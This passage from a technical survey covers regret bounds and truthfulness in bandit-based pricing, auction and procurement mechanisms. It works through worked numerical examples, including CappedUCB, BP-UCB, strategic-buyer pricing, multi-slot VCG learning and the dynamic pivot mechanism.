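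$$p\cdot\min\left\{k,\; n\left(\hat S(p) + r(p)\right)\right\}, \qquad r(p) = \frac{\alpha}{N(p)+1} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\hat S(p)}{N(p)+1}},$$

where $N(p)$ counts earlier offers at price $p$, $\hat S(p)$ is the share of them that buyers accepted, and $\alpha$ is of order $\log n$. The benchmark is the best single price, offered until the stock runs out. CappedUCB's regret is of order $(k\log n)^{2/3}$ for every distribution of values.

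The rate depends mainly on the stock because of the cap and the unusual bonus. The index never exceeds $pk$, the revenue from selling the whole stock at price $p$, so only prices that less than a fraction $k/n$ of buyers accept can have an inflated index. Because sales at these prices are rare, the bonus $r(p)$ is much smaller than UCB1's, and the seller needs fewer trials to reject them. Each price in the grid is $1+\delta$ times the one before. Restricting prices to this grid loses at most $\delta k$, learning loses about $(\log n)^2/\delta^2$, and setting $\delta = k^{-1/3}(\log n)^{2/3}$ makes the two equal.

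With a million buyers and 1,000 items, the bound is about 580 before constants, and the seller can earn at most 1,000. A bound of $n^{2/3} = 10{,}000$ would be useless because it exceeds that maximum. Babaioff and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on $k^{2/3}$ for all distributions, apart from logarithmic factors. If the revenue curve is concave and the stock is small enough relative to the number of buyers, a different $\delta$ gives a rate of $\sqrt k\log n$, with a constant that depends on the distribution.

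They contrast this with earlier pricing strategies by Besbes and Zeevi, which separate exploration from exploitation. Those strategies had regret of order $n^{3/4}$ when the stock was proportional to the number of buyers, and they relied on stronger assumptions about demand. Deterministic click auctions need that separation to be truthful, but a seller has no reason to accept it when each buyer comes only once.

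### A limited budget

Singla and Krause (2013), in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, study the reverse problem, in which the buyer sets the prices. A requester with budget $B$ meets up to $N$ workers one at a time and offers each a price for one task. A worker accepts if the price covers her private cost, which is drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The requester wants as many completed tasks as possible.

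More workers accept a higher price, so a bandit algorithm that counted only acceptances would learn to offer the maximum and soon run out of money. Singla and Krause's mechanism, BP-UCB, offers the price $p_i$ with the highest

$$\min\left\{\hat F_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},\; \frac{B}{N p_i}\right\},$$

where $\hat F_i$ is the share of the $n_i$ earlier offers at $p_i$ that workers accepted. The second term is the share of workers whom the requester could afford to pay at that price. The benchmark is the best single price $p^*$, at which the two shares are equal.

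For example, suppose costs are uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, the budget is 1,200 and there are 120,000 workers. At a price of 0.152, only 6.6 per cent of workers accept, but they use up the whole budget and complete about 7,870 tasks. At 0.5, the budget pays for only 2,400 tasks. At 0.12, about 3,000 workers accept and most of the budget is left unspent.

Singla and Krause divide regret into three parts: the loss from the grid, offers that workers reject because the price is too low, and money wasted because the price is too high. The bound grows as $\ln B$ for each price that is too low but stays constant for each price that is too high. The requester can compute from the start the cap on how many tasks an expensive price would buy, so it tries such a price only when it has underestimated how many workers accept a better one.

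They choose a grid with ratio $1+\alpha$ and argue that setting $\alpha$ to about $(\ln B)/B$ makes total regret logarithmic, but they overlook that a finer grid has more prices. With that $\alpha$, on the order of $B/\ln B$ prices lie below $p^*$, and each adds at least the order of $\ln B$ to the bound, so the bound grows at least linearly in $B$. A coarser grid with $\alpha$ of about $1/\sqrt B$ avoids this problem. For smooth cost distributions, the bound is then of order $\sqrt B$ up to logarithmic factors, so regret per unit of budget still tends to zero as $B$ grows.

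The experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$. With simulated uniform costs, BP-UCB completed over 150 per cent more tasks than an earlier posted-price mechanism. Singla and Krause had tuned the earlier mechanism's parameters by hand because the recommended ones did not work. BP-UCB did about as well as a version of the mechanism that sees each worker's cost. To get more realistic costs, they asked 1,200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk what monthly payment they would want for showing banner advertisements on their social network page. With costs drawn from the answers, BP-UCB completed over 180 per cent more tasks than the earlier mechanism.

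These workers named a price for a hypothetical service, and none of them accepted or refused an offer from BP-UCB. The survey therefore shows that the mechanism can handle an irregular cost distribution, but not how workers would respond to its offers. All the mechanisms did poorly when simulated workers with uniformly distributed costs arrived in order of rising cost.

BP-UCB also treats all workers as equally good. Buyers who must also learn about quality often ask for cost bids instead, as in Jain, Gujar and colleagues (2015), *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance*, and Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*.

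### When the same buyer returns

Many display advertising auctions have a single bidder, so the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, works as a posted price. The same advertiser may face thousands of these prices a day. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, show that UCB gives such an advertiser a strong reason to refuse good prices.

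Suppose a buyer values every impression at 0.8 and the seller runs UCB1 for a million rounds on the prices 0.1, 0.2 through 0.9. If she accepts every price up to 0.8, UCB1 soon settles on 0.8, and she gains about 2,600 in total. If she refuses everything above 0.1, it settles on 0.1 and she gains about 650,000. The seller's revenue falls from about 797,000 to 93,000.

Ordinary regret does not measure this loss because it takes the buyer's refusals as given. With those refusals, the best fixed price was 0.1, which would have earned 100,000, so UCB1 appears to have done well. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer. They assume that the seller announces its algorithm and that the buyer then chooses her most profitable response.

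The seller can limit this loss only if the buyer cares less about the future than the seller does. Amin and colleagues find this plausible in advertising, because showing an ad to someone who has just looked at a product soon loses its value. They multiply the buyer's surplus in round $t$ by a discount factor $\gamma_t$ that never increases from one round to the next, and call $T_\gamma = \sum_t \gamma_t$ her horizon. If each round is worth 1 per cent less to her than the one before, her horizon is at most about 100 rounds, however long the run.

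Their first algorithm, Monotone, is for a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by $\beta < 1$ after each refusal and keeps it the same after each purchase. Once the buyer starts to buy, she never stops. One more refusal costs her a purchase now and saves her a share $1-\beta$ of the price in every later round, which is worth at most about $(1-\beta)T_\gamma$ times the price. She therefore starts buying at the latest when the price has fallen to around

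$$\frac{v}{1+(1-\beta)T_\gamma}.$$

When $\beta$ is near 1, the buyer gains less by refusing a price, but the price takes longer to reach her value. With $\beta = \sqrt T/(1+\sqrt T)$, strategic regret is at most of order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, a buyer with a horizon $T_\gamma$ of 100 can push the price about 9 per cent below her value. With a horizon of 1,000, she may be able to push it down to half her value.

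Their second algorithm, Phased, allows her value to be drawn anew from a fixed distribution each round. It works in phases that double in length. Each phase starts with trials that offer every price a fixed number of times, and the rest of the phase offers the price that earned the most in those trials. She has no reason to lie after the trials, because the seller ignores her later answers. Lying during the trials immediately loses her surplus, and the seller makes the trials longer than learning alone would require to increase that loss. For a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, regret is of order $T^\alpha + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$ up to logarithmic factors.

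### Why discounting is necessary

Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has strategic regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$ for some buyer. The proof turns a whole run into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for her value, picks round $t$ with probability $\gamma_t/T_\gamma$, and gives her the outcome of that round in a run where a buyer with the reported value responds optimally to the algorithm. Her expected gain is her discounted surplus from such a run divided by $T_\gamma$, so reporting honestly is optimal.

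In any truthful single sale, the seller earns at least 0.1 less than the buyer's value for some possible value, because if the seller took nearly the full value from every buyer, those with high values would report low ones. Amin and colleagues show that the strategic regret over the run is at least $T_\gamma$ times the shortfall in the single sale.

Without discounting, $T_\gamma = T$ and regret is linear in $T$. The seller can still learn the buyer's value, for example by offering random prices that ignore her answers, but it cannot profit from what it learns.

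### Limiting one bidder's influence

When there are several bidders, the seller can limit how much any one of them affects later prices. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (2018) does this with differential privacy, which statisticians use to protect personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$.

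The seller learns the reserve price with a private algorithm. In each round it also privately computes an approximate second price and offers selected bidders the higher of the two as a take-it-or-leave-it price. Without this second step, a bid could affect later rounds through the other bidders, who see their own outcomes and may react to them.

For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ covers everything that happens after a bid, and a bidder's future surplus is at most 100. A lie can then raise that surplus by at most about 0.1, so a lie that costs her more than that in the current round does not benefit her. Lies that cost less may still benefit her, so truthfulness is only approximate. This approach also needs data from other bidders, because a price cannot follow a lone buyer's value while barely responding to her answers. This is consistent with the lower bound of Amin and colleagues.

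### Current rates

For one returning buyer with a fixed value, later algorithms greatly improved on Monotone. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Monotone can have regret below order $\sqrt T$. It also gives an algorithm outside that family whose regret is within a factor of $\log T$ of the lower bound for all algorithms. The main idea is to punish false refusals, for instance by repeating a refused price for several rounds before lowering it, so that a buyer who lies misses several purchases.

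Drutsa reduced the dependence on $T$ to $\log\log T$ in 2017. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) notes that this is the best possible dependence for posted prices when the discount rate is a constant below 1. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) achieves the same rate with prices that never fall, the opposite of Monotone.

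In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) removes the dependence on $T$ by offering two contracts in each round instead of one price. The table compares the upper bounds for geometric discounting, ignoring constants, and gives their values for a million rounds and a horizon of 100.

| Mechanism | Order of strategic regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone (2013) | $T_\gamma\sqrt T$ | 100,000 |
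| Posted prices, Drutsa (2017) | $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma\,\log\log T$ | 1,200 |
| Posted prices, Haghtalab and others (2022) | $\log T + T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$ | 470 |
| Two-item menus, Zuo | $T_\gamma$ | 100 |

Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The seller offers a menu of two contracts: the item for certain at a price of 0.48, or, for 0.24, a 60 per cent chance of getting it. A buyer with a value of 0.7 gains 0.22 from the first contract and 0.18 from the second, while one with a value of 0.5 gains 0.02 from the first and 0.06 from the second. Her choice therefore shows which half of the interval contains her value. The seller repeats the menu for long enough that choosing the wrong contract would cost her more than she could gain later, and it stops selling to her permanently if she switches contracts. It then narrows the interval and starts again.

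When a buyer refuses a price, the seller loses the whole sale, even if the seller has little left to learn. With a menu, the loss per round is proportional to the width of the interval, so the losses shrink as the seller learns and add up to order $T_\gamma$. Zuo proves that no menu can do better. The seller must know the discount factor and be able to sell a chance of getting the item, a fraction of it or a lower level of service.

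Zuo also shows that the seller would not earn more by asking this buyer for her value. For any mechanism in which she reports her value once, never does better by lying and is always willing to continue, some sequence of menus earns at least as much. If two reports lead to the same allocation at different prices, the seller charges the lower price and adds the difference, adjusted for discounting, to the next round's payment.

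All these sellers commit to an algorithm in advance. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, study a seller who cannot commit and sets each price based on what it has learned. Earlier work found that if all buyers plan ahead and are patient enough, the seller may give the item away in every round. Patel and colleagues show that this outcome disappears if some buyers are naive and buy whenever the price is below their value. In a natural family of equilibria, the seller earns at least a constant fraction of what it could earn with commitment, even if very few buyers are naive.

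Over only two rounds, however, adding naive buyers to a population where most buyers plan ahead can reduce revenue. A refusal is stronger evidence of a low value when it might come from a naive buyer, so buyers who plan ahead refuse more often.

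## Several advertising slots and hired workers (2012 to 2021)

The click auctions described so far had one slot, so an advertiser either won a round or lost it. A search page has several slots, and a buyer may want several workers on the same task. In these settings, one round produces data about several agents, which speeds up learning. But payments are harder to set, because a higher bid may only move an advertiser from the second slot to the first, and the auctioneer does not see which clicks she would have received in the second.

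### A page with several slots

Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues (2014), in *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities*, assume that users read a page from top to bottom. A user who looks at agent $i$'s advertisement clicks on it with probability $q_i$, its quality. After each slot, the user either reads on or stops. The share of users who reach slot $j$ is the slot's prominence $\Lambda_j$, which is 1 for the top slot. Agent $i$'s advertisement therefore gets $\Lambda_j q_i$ clicks per round on average when it is in slot $j$. In the simpler version of the model, prominence depends only on the slot. In the fuller version, it also depends on the advertisements higher up, since users may stop reading after one that satisfies them.

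This structure makes learning possible. Earlier work had shown that if click rates can be unrelated across pairs of advertisement and slot, a mechanism that is truthful for every click realisation has regret of order $T$.

Gatti and colleagues measure regret as the revenue lost relative to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism with full information. VCG extends the second-price auction by charging each agent for the welfare that the others lose because she takes part.

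| Advertiser | Value per click | Quality | Slot | VCG price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | First | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.16 | Second | 0.31 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.05 | None | – |

Without A, B would move up and gain 0.04 per round, and C would take the second slot and gain 0.025. A therefore owes 0.065 per round, or 0.65 per click. B owes 0.025 per round, so total VCG revenue is 0.09 per round.

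When only the qualities are unknown, the mechanism A-VCG1 explores first and then commits. It rotates the advertisements through the slots free of charge and divides each click by the prominence of its slot, so a click in the second slot counts double in this example. It then adds a confidence bonus to each measured quality to get an upper bound, ranks agents by that bound times their bid, and charges VCG prices computed from the bounds.

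With $k$ agents and $s$ slots, A-VCG1's revenue regret is at most of order $k^{1/3}s^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the lowest prominence. More slots mean more lost revenue per exploration round but also more data, so the bound grows more slowly than $s$. In the example, A-VCG1 explores for about 40,600 of a million rounds and earns about 3,700 less than the 90,000 that VCG would earn. With its constants included, the bound is about 325,000, and it falls below VCG's total revenue only in runs of more than roughly 58 million rounds.

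With several slots, A-VCG1 is not truthful for every click realisation, although Gatti and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose the auctioneer has measured the qualities exactly. If A bids 0.70 instead of 1.00, she drops to the second slot and pays 0.50 per click instead of 0.65. On average, this reduces her gain per round from 0.035 to 0.025. But in a run where everyone who clicked on her advertisement in the first slot would also have clicked on it in the second, she would have gained more with the lower bid. So although the mechanism has the high regret of a strictly truthful one, it is truthful only on average over the clicks that follow exploration, and only if the auctioneer has the prominences right.

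If advertisements affect one another and the auctioneer knows how, a similar mechanism still has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The bound now grows as $s^{4/3}$ and is inversely proportional to the lowest quality. But in simulations, regret hardly depended on the lowest quality, so that factor may be an artifact of the proof.

### When the slot effects are unknown

If the auctioneer knows the qualities but not the prominences, it can still rank the advertisements correctly, because the best order is by $q_i v_i$ whatever the prominences are. It needs the prominences only to compute payments, and it can use clicks in their place. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the result for an advertisement of quality $q$ in slot $j$, divided by $q$, is $\Lambda_j$ on average. The mechanism A-VCG2 therefore bases an agent's payment on clicks in her own slot and the slots below it. The average payments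 are exactly those of VCG, so expected regret is zero.

This mechanism is also truthful only on average over clicks, as Gatti and colleagues show with an example. Three advertisers have qualities of 0.5, 1 and 1 and values per click of 4, 1 and 0.5. The second advertiser gets the second slot if she bids honestly. If users click on both advertisements shown, she pays 0.5 and gains 0.5. If she bid 3 instead, she would get the first slot, and with the same two clicks the auctioneer would pay her 1, for a gain of 2. But if half of users reach the second slot, she gains 0.25 per round on average by bidding honestly and loses 0.25 on average by bidding 3. An honest advertiser never loses money in a round, but the auctioneer sometimes pays out more than it collects.

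Bid resampling also works with several slots. For every click realisation, it is truthful on average over the mechanism's own random draws, provided that an advertisement clicked in a low slot would also have been clicked in a higher one. If the auctioneer changes each bid with probability $m$, revenue regret is at most $2s^2 m\,v_{\max}T$, which is constant in $T$ when $m = 1/T$.

| Unknown to the auctioneer | Truthfulness | Revenue regret |
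|---|---|---|
| Qualities | On average over clicks after exploration | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Prominences | On average over clicks | 0 |
| Prominences | On average over the mechanism's draws | Constant |
| Prominences | For every click realisation, without random draws | $T$ |
| Qualities and prominences | On average over the mechanism's draws | $T^{2/3}$ |
| How each advertisement affects those below it | For every click realisation, without random draws | $T$ |

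The regret in the fourth row is linear because strict truthfulness allows each advertisement to compete for only one slot. The auctioneer must divide the advertisers into groups, one for each slot, and if the two best are in the same group, the auctioneer can never show both. The example with A's lower bid suggests that this restriction applies even when the auctioneer knows the prominences, since the auctioneer still cannot see whether a particular user would have read on and clicked.

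When qualities and prominences are both unknown, the mechanism A-VCG3 first estimates the qualities from clicks in the top slot and then uses bid resampling. It has stopped learning by then, so each later round is a separate auction and can have its own random bid changes. For three advertisers and a million rounds, the recommended $m$ is about 0.005, so the auctioneer changes each bid about 4,700 times in a run. Refunds therefore average out within the run, which they can't do in a UCB mechanism with resampling because it draws only once per run.

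The $T^{2/3}$ in that row comes from the separate exploration phase. To avoid it, the auctioneer would need a monotone rule that learns throughout. Gatti and colleagues tried UCB1 with a separate estimate for each advertisement in each slot, and with one estimate per advertisement that weights clicks by slot. They also tried NewCB with a single set of active agents and with a separate set for each slot. None of these rules was monotone, and Gatti and colleagues leave open whether regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible.

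In the last row, small estimation errors make the natural rule non-monotone. Suppose all qualities are 1, and two advertisers with values of 0.85 and 1 compete for the slot above a third, whose value is 1.4. The auctioneer estimates that all users read on after the first advertisement and 90 per cent after the second, but the true figure for the first is 89 per cent. If the third advertiser bids her true value, the auctioneer places her below the second, and 90 per cent of users see her. If she bids 1.6, the estimated share of users who reach her advertisement has more weight in the auctioneer's choice, so he places her below the first, and only 89 per cent see her. Gatti and colleagues conclude that every strictly truthful mechanism has linear regret in this setting. Their proof only suggests this, because another rule might stay monotone while the estimates are imprecise and still converge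 to the best choice.

### Hiring enough workers to reach a target

A buyer in procurement may care more about getting a reliable answer at low cost than about finding the best worker. Jain and colleagues study a buyer with $T$ yes-or-no questions and $k$ workers. Worker $i$ answers correctly with unknown probability $q_i \geq 0.5$ and has a private cost per question. For each question, the buyer wants the cheapest set of workers whose combined answer is wrong with probability below $\alpha$. Regret is the extra cost compared with always hiring that set. The model assumes that hiring everyone always keeps the error probability below $\alpha$, and that the buyer learns the right answer after each question, as a firm advising on shares would by the end of the trading day.

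Their mechanism, CCB-S, keeps an upper and a lower bound on each worker's quality,

$$\hat q_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ counts the questions worker $i$ has answered and $\delta$ is a permitted probability of error. For each question, it finds the cheapest set that would meet the target if every quality equalled its upper bound. If that set also meets the target at the lower bounds, the buyer hires it for the rest of the run. Otherwise the buyer hires everyone for this question and updates the bounds. The upper bounds keep a cheap set in consideration until the data rule it out, and the lower bounds stop the buyer from relying on it too early.

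For example, suppose five workers each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and charge 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 per question. The buyer takes a majority vote of one, three or five workers, accepts an error rate of up to 13 per cent, and has 100,000 questions. One worker is wrong too often, but a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, so the best set costs 3 per question. With $\delta = 1/T$ and measured qualities equal to the true ones, the buyer needs about 1,400 questions to rule out using one worker. After about 10,300, the lower bounds are high enough for the buyer to confirm that three workers are enough. Hiring all five until then adds about 41,000 to the minimum total cost of 300,000.

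The proof applies the confidence bounds to one question at a time, but they should hold for all questions at once because when the buyer stops learning depends on the data. Setting $\delta = 1/T^2$ achieves this and nearly doubles the length of the learning phase in the example.

### Why the workers report their costs honestly

A version of the algorithm for known costs saves money by adding just enough workers to the cheap set to meet the target at the lower bounds. Jain and colleagues could not use it with private costs, because reported costs would then affect whom the buyer learns about, and a worker might lose work by reporting a lower cost. CCB-S hires everyone until learning stops, so the data collected up to any question before then do not depend on what the workers report.

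If a worker lowers her reported cost and the cheapest set already included her, that set stays the cheapest. Otherwise, either the cheapest set stays the same or a set that includes her replaces it. If the buyer would have stopped learning with her in the chosen set, it still does. If the buyer would have stopped without her in the set, she would have received no more work after that point, so her lower report cannot leave her with less. The allocation rule is therefore monotone for any sequence of right and wrong answers.

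Reported costs still affect when learning stops, so the buyer may not know how much work a worker would have received if they had reported a higher cost. CCB-S avoids this problem by resampling bids, which makes it truthful on average over the mechanism's own random draws, whatever the answers turn out to be.

The number of learning questions grows only as $\log T$ for a fixed separation, the smallest distance between any set's error rate and the target. If the workers in the example were right 77.5 per cent of the time, three would still meet the target, with an error rate of 12.9 per cent, but the buyer would need more than 9 million questions to confirm this. It would hire all five for the whole run and overspend by 400,000, so worst-case regret is linear in $T$. Large groups are also likely to contain a set whose error rate is close to the target, because 20 workers form about a million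 different sets and the separation is the smallest distance across all of them.

Jain and colleagues suggest choosing the set of workers with a stricter accuracy target than the one it must pass. In their simulation, the buyer looked for a set with 95 per cent accuracy and stopped learning once it was sure of 90 per cent. This shortens the learning phase, but the buyer may then pay for accuracy it doesn't need.

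The simulation had 1,100 workers and 10,000 questions. Hiring everyone cost about 19,500 per question, although fewer than 20 well-chosen workers would have met the 90 per cent target. CCB-SE, a variant designed for such cases, drops expensive, inaccurate workers during learning and keeps the rule monotone. Its costs fell sharply after a few questions. None of the algorithms missed the target in 1,200 runs.

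### Private costs and private capacities

In *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (2015), Bhat, Jain and colleagues consider a buyer who needs $L$ units of a good, such as a generic drug. Each supplier privately knows her cost per unit and how many units she can deliver, and the buyer must learn the quality of her goods. A unit of quality $q_i$ is worth $Rq_i$ to the buyer on average. The buyer wants to maximise this value minus payments. Unlike welfare, this objective depends on how much profit suppliers make.

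Their mechanism for known qualities, 2D-OPT, replaces each supplier's cost by a virtual cost,

$$H_i = c_i + \frac{F_i(c_i\mid k_i)}{f_i(c_i\mid k_i)},$$

where $k_i$ is her capacity and $F_i$ and $f_i$ are the distribution function and density of her cost, which everyone knows. The second term reflects what it costs the buyer to accept higher reports. If costs are uniform between 0 and 1, an offer of $p$ succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $p^2$ on average. Each extra unit of probability then costs $2p$, which is the virtual cost.

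In the earlier procurement example, two suppliers did work worth 0.9 and 0.7 at costs of 0.3 and 0.4, and the buyer paid the first supplier 0.6. With virtual costs of 0.6 and 0.8, the first supplier's net value to the buyer is 0.3 and the second's is $-0.1$. The first would keep the job with any reported cost up to 0.45, so the buyer now pays her only 0.45. But if her cost were 0.5, the buyer would hire nobody and a possible surplus of 0.4 would be lost.

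2D-OPT buys from the supplier with the highest $Rq_i - H_i$ up to her capacity, then from the next, and stops when this difference becomes negative. It pays each supplier her critical payment for each unit. Suppliers cannot overstate their capacity, because the buyer would notice when they failed to deliver. They could understate it to create scarcity, so truthfulness requires that the allocation rule be monotone and that an honest supplier's profit never fall when she reports more capacity. Both conditions hold if the virtual cost $H_i$ never falls as cost rises and never rises as capacity rises.

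When the qualities are unknown, 2D-UCB buys one unit at a time from the supplier with the highest

$$R\,\hat q_i^{+} - H_i$$

among those with capacity left, where $\hat q_i^{+}$ is the upper confidence bound on her quality. It sets payments by the version of bid resampling for a known cost ceiling.

Bhat and colleagues state that this is truthful on average over the quality of the units, the other suppliers' honest reports and the mechanism's draws. But the published proof has the same gap as it would for the original UCB1, because the confidence bonus contains $\ln t$, where $t$ is the current unit's number. Replacing $\ln t$ with $\ln L$ closes the gap. The proof then works for any fixed reports by the other suppliers, so honesty would be best whatever they report.

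2D-UCB has no regret bound. In simulations with five suppliers and between 1,000 and 100,000 units, its average profit per unit approached that of 2D-OPT with known qualities, and did so faster than four versions of explore-then-commit. These simulations mainly tested how well 2D-UCB learns quality, because with $R = 30$ and costs uniform between 0 and 1, a difference in quality of 0.07 outweighs any difference in virtual cost. For the same reason, they barely tested the loss from resampling. With $m = 0.1$, the buyer raises at least one of the five reports in 41 per cent of runs, however many units it buys, but this seldom changes the choice of supplier much when costs matter so little.

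### Choosing a set of workers in every round

Gao, Huang and colleagues, in *Auction-Based Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms with Strategic Arms*, do without random payments. Their buyer has a budget $B$ and hires a fixed number of workers in each round. The workers might be phone users who collect data, a setting that Xiao, An and colleagues (2021), in *CMAB-based Reverse Auction for Unknown Worker Recruitment in Mobile Crowdsensing*, also study. Workers report their costs once, at the start. The mechanism, AUCB, hires those with the highest ratio of UCB index to reported cost. If $j$ is the best worker it leaves out, it pays each hired worker $i$

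$$\min\left\{\frac{I_i}{I_j}\,b_j,\; c_{\max}\right\},$$

where $I_i$ is her index, $b_j$ is $j$'s reported cost and $c_{\max}$ is the highest permitted cost.

This is the procurement version of UCB with second-price charges, and it has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues define truthfulness by a worker's payoff in a single round, although she makes one report for the whole run. Suppose the buyer hires one of two workers per round, both with a cost of 1. A always delivers 0.6 and B 0.5, and each worker's index is her average plus $0.5/\sqrt n$, as in the example with two advertisers. After one trial each, an honest A gets three of the next four jobs and makes a profit of 0.26. If she reports a cost of 1.11, she gets only two jobs but makes 0.41. As in the auction, losing the first job to B raises A's next price, from 1.10 to 1.29.

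The journal version, *Combination of Auction Theory and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), describes the guarantee more precisely as truthfulness in one round. In Li's (2024) later model of repeated advertising auctions, which uses a two-stage selection, advertisers bid once, before the first round, and aim to maximise their utility over the whole run.

The regret bound for AUCB grows as $\log B$. The benchmark is a buyer who knows every worker's quality and pays each worker exactly her bid. It has the same drawback as Zhang and Luo's benchmark, because if workers overstate their costs, the benchmark buyer also pays more, so regret does not show the actual buyer's resulting loss.

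### Where the lower regret comes from

The table compares the main mechanisms. An improvement means regret that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$.

| Mechanism | Private | Learned | Truthfulness | Regret | Source of any improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-VCG1 | Value per click | Qualities | On average over clicks after exploration | $T^{2/3}$, revenue | None |
| A-VCG2 | Value per click | Nothing | On average over clicks | 0, revenue | Known qualities fix the ranking; weaker truthfulness allows the payments |
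| A-VCG3 | Value per click | Qualities | For every click realisation, on average over draws | $T^{2/3}$, revenue | None |
| CCB-S | Cost | Accuracy of workers | For every realisation of answers, on average over draws | $\log T$ at a fixed separation; $T$ in the worst case | Regret measured at a fixed separation |
| 2D-UCB | Cost and capacity | Quality of suppliers | On average over quality, others' reports and draws | No bound | None proved |
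| AUCB | Cost | Quality of workers | Within one round | $\log B$ with honest bids | Weaker truthfulness; regret measured at fixed gaps |

Dividing the work among several agents gives the buyer or auctioneer more data per round. This reduces the effect of the number of slots or workers on regret but leaves the power of $T$ unchanged, so it does not account for any of these improvements. For example, A-VCG1 collects data from every slot and still has regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

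CCB-S uses random payments because the buyer does not know the fixed separation. They let the buyer stop learning as soon as the data allow, even though the stopping time depends on the reported costs. If the buyer knew the separation, it could fix the length of the learning phase in advance, as Δ-UCB does using its tolerance, and then calculate each worker's critical payment from the data. It would not need random payments, and regret would still be logarithmic.

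## Agents who learn their own values or costs (2010 to 2026)

Most of the mechanisms described so far assume that agents know their own values or costs from the start, so only the auctioneer has to learn. But a firm that leases a radio frequency or rents computing power may learn the resource's value only by using it. An agent's honest report then changes as it learns, and the mechanism's allocations determine how much it can learn.

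### Charging for present and future losses

Economists first solved this problem for agents and planners who share a correct prior, meaning the same beliefs about what agents might learn and how likely each possibility is. In the mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, all agents report their current private information in every period. The planner then makes the choice $a^*$ that maximises expected welfare over the whole future, with each period counting $\gamma < 1$ times as much as the one before. Let $W$ be that maximum, $W_{-i}$ the maximum for the other agents if $i$ were absent, and $a_{-i}$ the choice the planner would then make. Agent $i$ pays

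$$p_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left[v_j(a_{-i}) - v_j(a^*)\right] + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}[W_{-i}' \mid a_{-i}] - \mathbb{E}[W_{-i}' \mid a^*]\right),$$

where $v_j$ is agent $j$'s value in the current period and $W_{-i}'$ is the value of $W_{-i}$ in the next one. The sum is what the others lose now because of her presence, and the last term is what they lose later.

For example, suppose a machine can do one job per period, three agents have jobs worth 10, 6 and 4, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Doing the job worth 10 first delays each of the others by one period. This costs their owners $0.1 \times 6 = 0.60$ and $0.09 \times 4 = 0.36$, so the first agent pays 0.96. In a one-off sale of a single turn, she would pay 6.

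The price also includes the value of learning. Suppose agents A, B and C compete for a licence in every period. It is worth 0.8 per period to A and 0.45 to C, and both know this. It is worth either 0 or 1 per period to B, with equal probability, and she would learn which by using it for one period. Giving A the licence forever yields a discounted total of 8. The planner tries B first because doing so, and returning to A if the licence is worth 0 to B, yields an expected total of 8.6.

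When a single item is for sale in each period, the formula reduces to a price of $(1-\gamma)W_{-i}$ for the winner, and losers pay nothing. B therefore pays $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$ for a licence that is worth only 0.5 to her on average. She accepts an expected loss of 0.3 in the first period because, if her value is 1, she will gain 0.2 in every later period. Her total expected gain is 0.6, which equals the welfare her presence adds.

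If the licence were worth 0.95 to A instead, the planner would give it to A, who would pay 0.70. This price is higher than either rival's expected value for the licence, because without A the planner could try B and fall back on C. With only two agents, the planner would have no one to fall back on, so the winner would pay her rival's current expected value.

The best policy in this auction gives each agent an index and picks the agent with the highest one, as UCB does. An agent's index is the highest discounted average value she could provide if the planner could stop at any time. B's index is 0.91, while her mean is 0.5. The difference acts as an exploration bonus, but the planner derives it from the prior instead of a confidence interval.

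### Why the policy must be optimal

An agent who reports honestly expects a total gain of $W - W_{-i}$ from any point onwards. If she lies once and is honest afterwards, she expects the welfare that results from the lie, minus the same $W_{-i}$. No lie can raise welfare above its maximum, so honesty is best whatever the other agents currently know. Bergemann and Välimäki call this property periodic ex-post incentive compatibility. An agent may still have regrets once she learns more, since B may pay for a trial and find that the licence is worthless to her. But no agent ever expects to gain by leaving the mechanism, and no payment is negative.

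The argument fails if the policy is only nearly optimal. Suppose the planner in the first example gave the licence to the agent with the highest current expected value. An honest B would never get a trial. If she claimed an expected value of 0.85, she could buy a trial for 0.8, keep the licence if it turned out to be worth 1, and gain 0.6 on average. By lying, she would correct the planner's mistake and receive the whole improvement. The same would happen if the planner used the wrong prior and believed that the licence was always worth 0.5 to B.

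UCB needs no prior, but it makes mistakes throughout the run. An agent who can foresee a mistake may gain by correcting it with a false report. UCB also does not estimate $W_{-i}$, which depends on everything the other agents might still learn.

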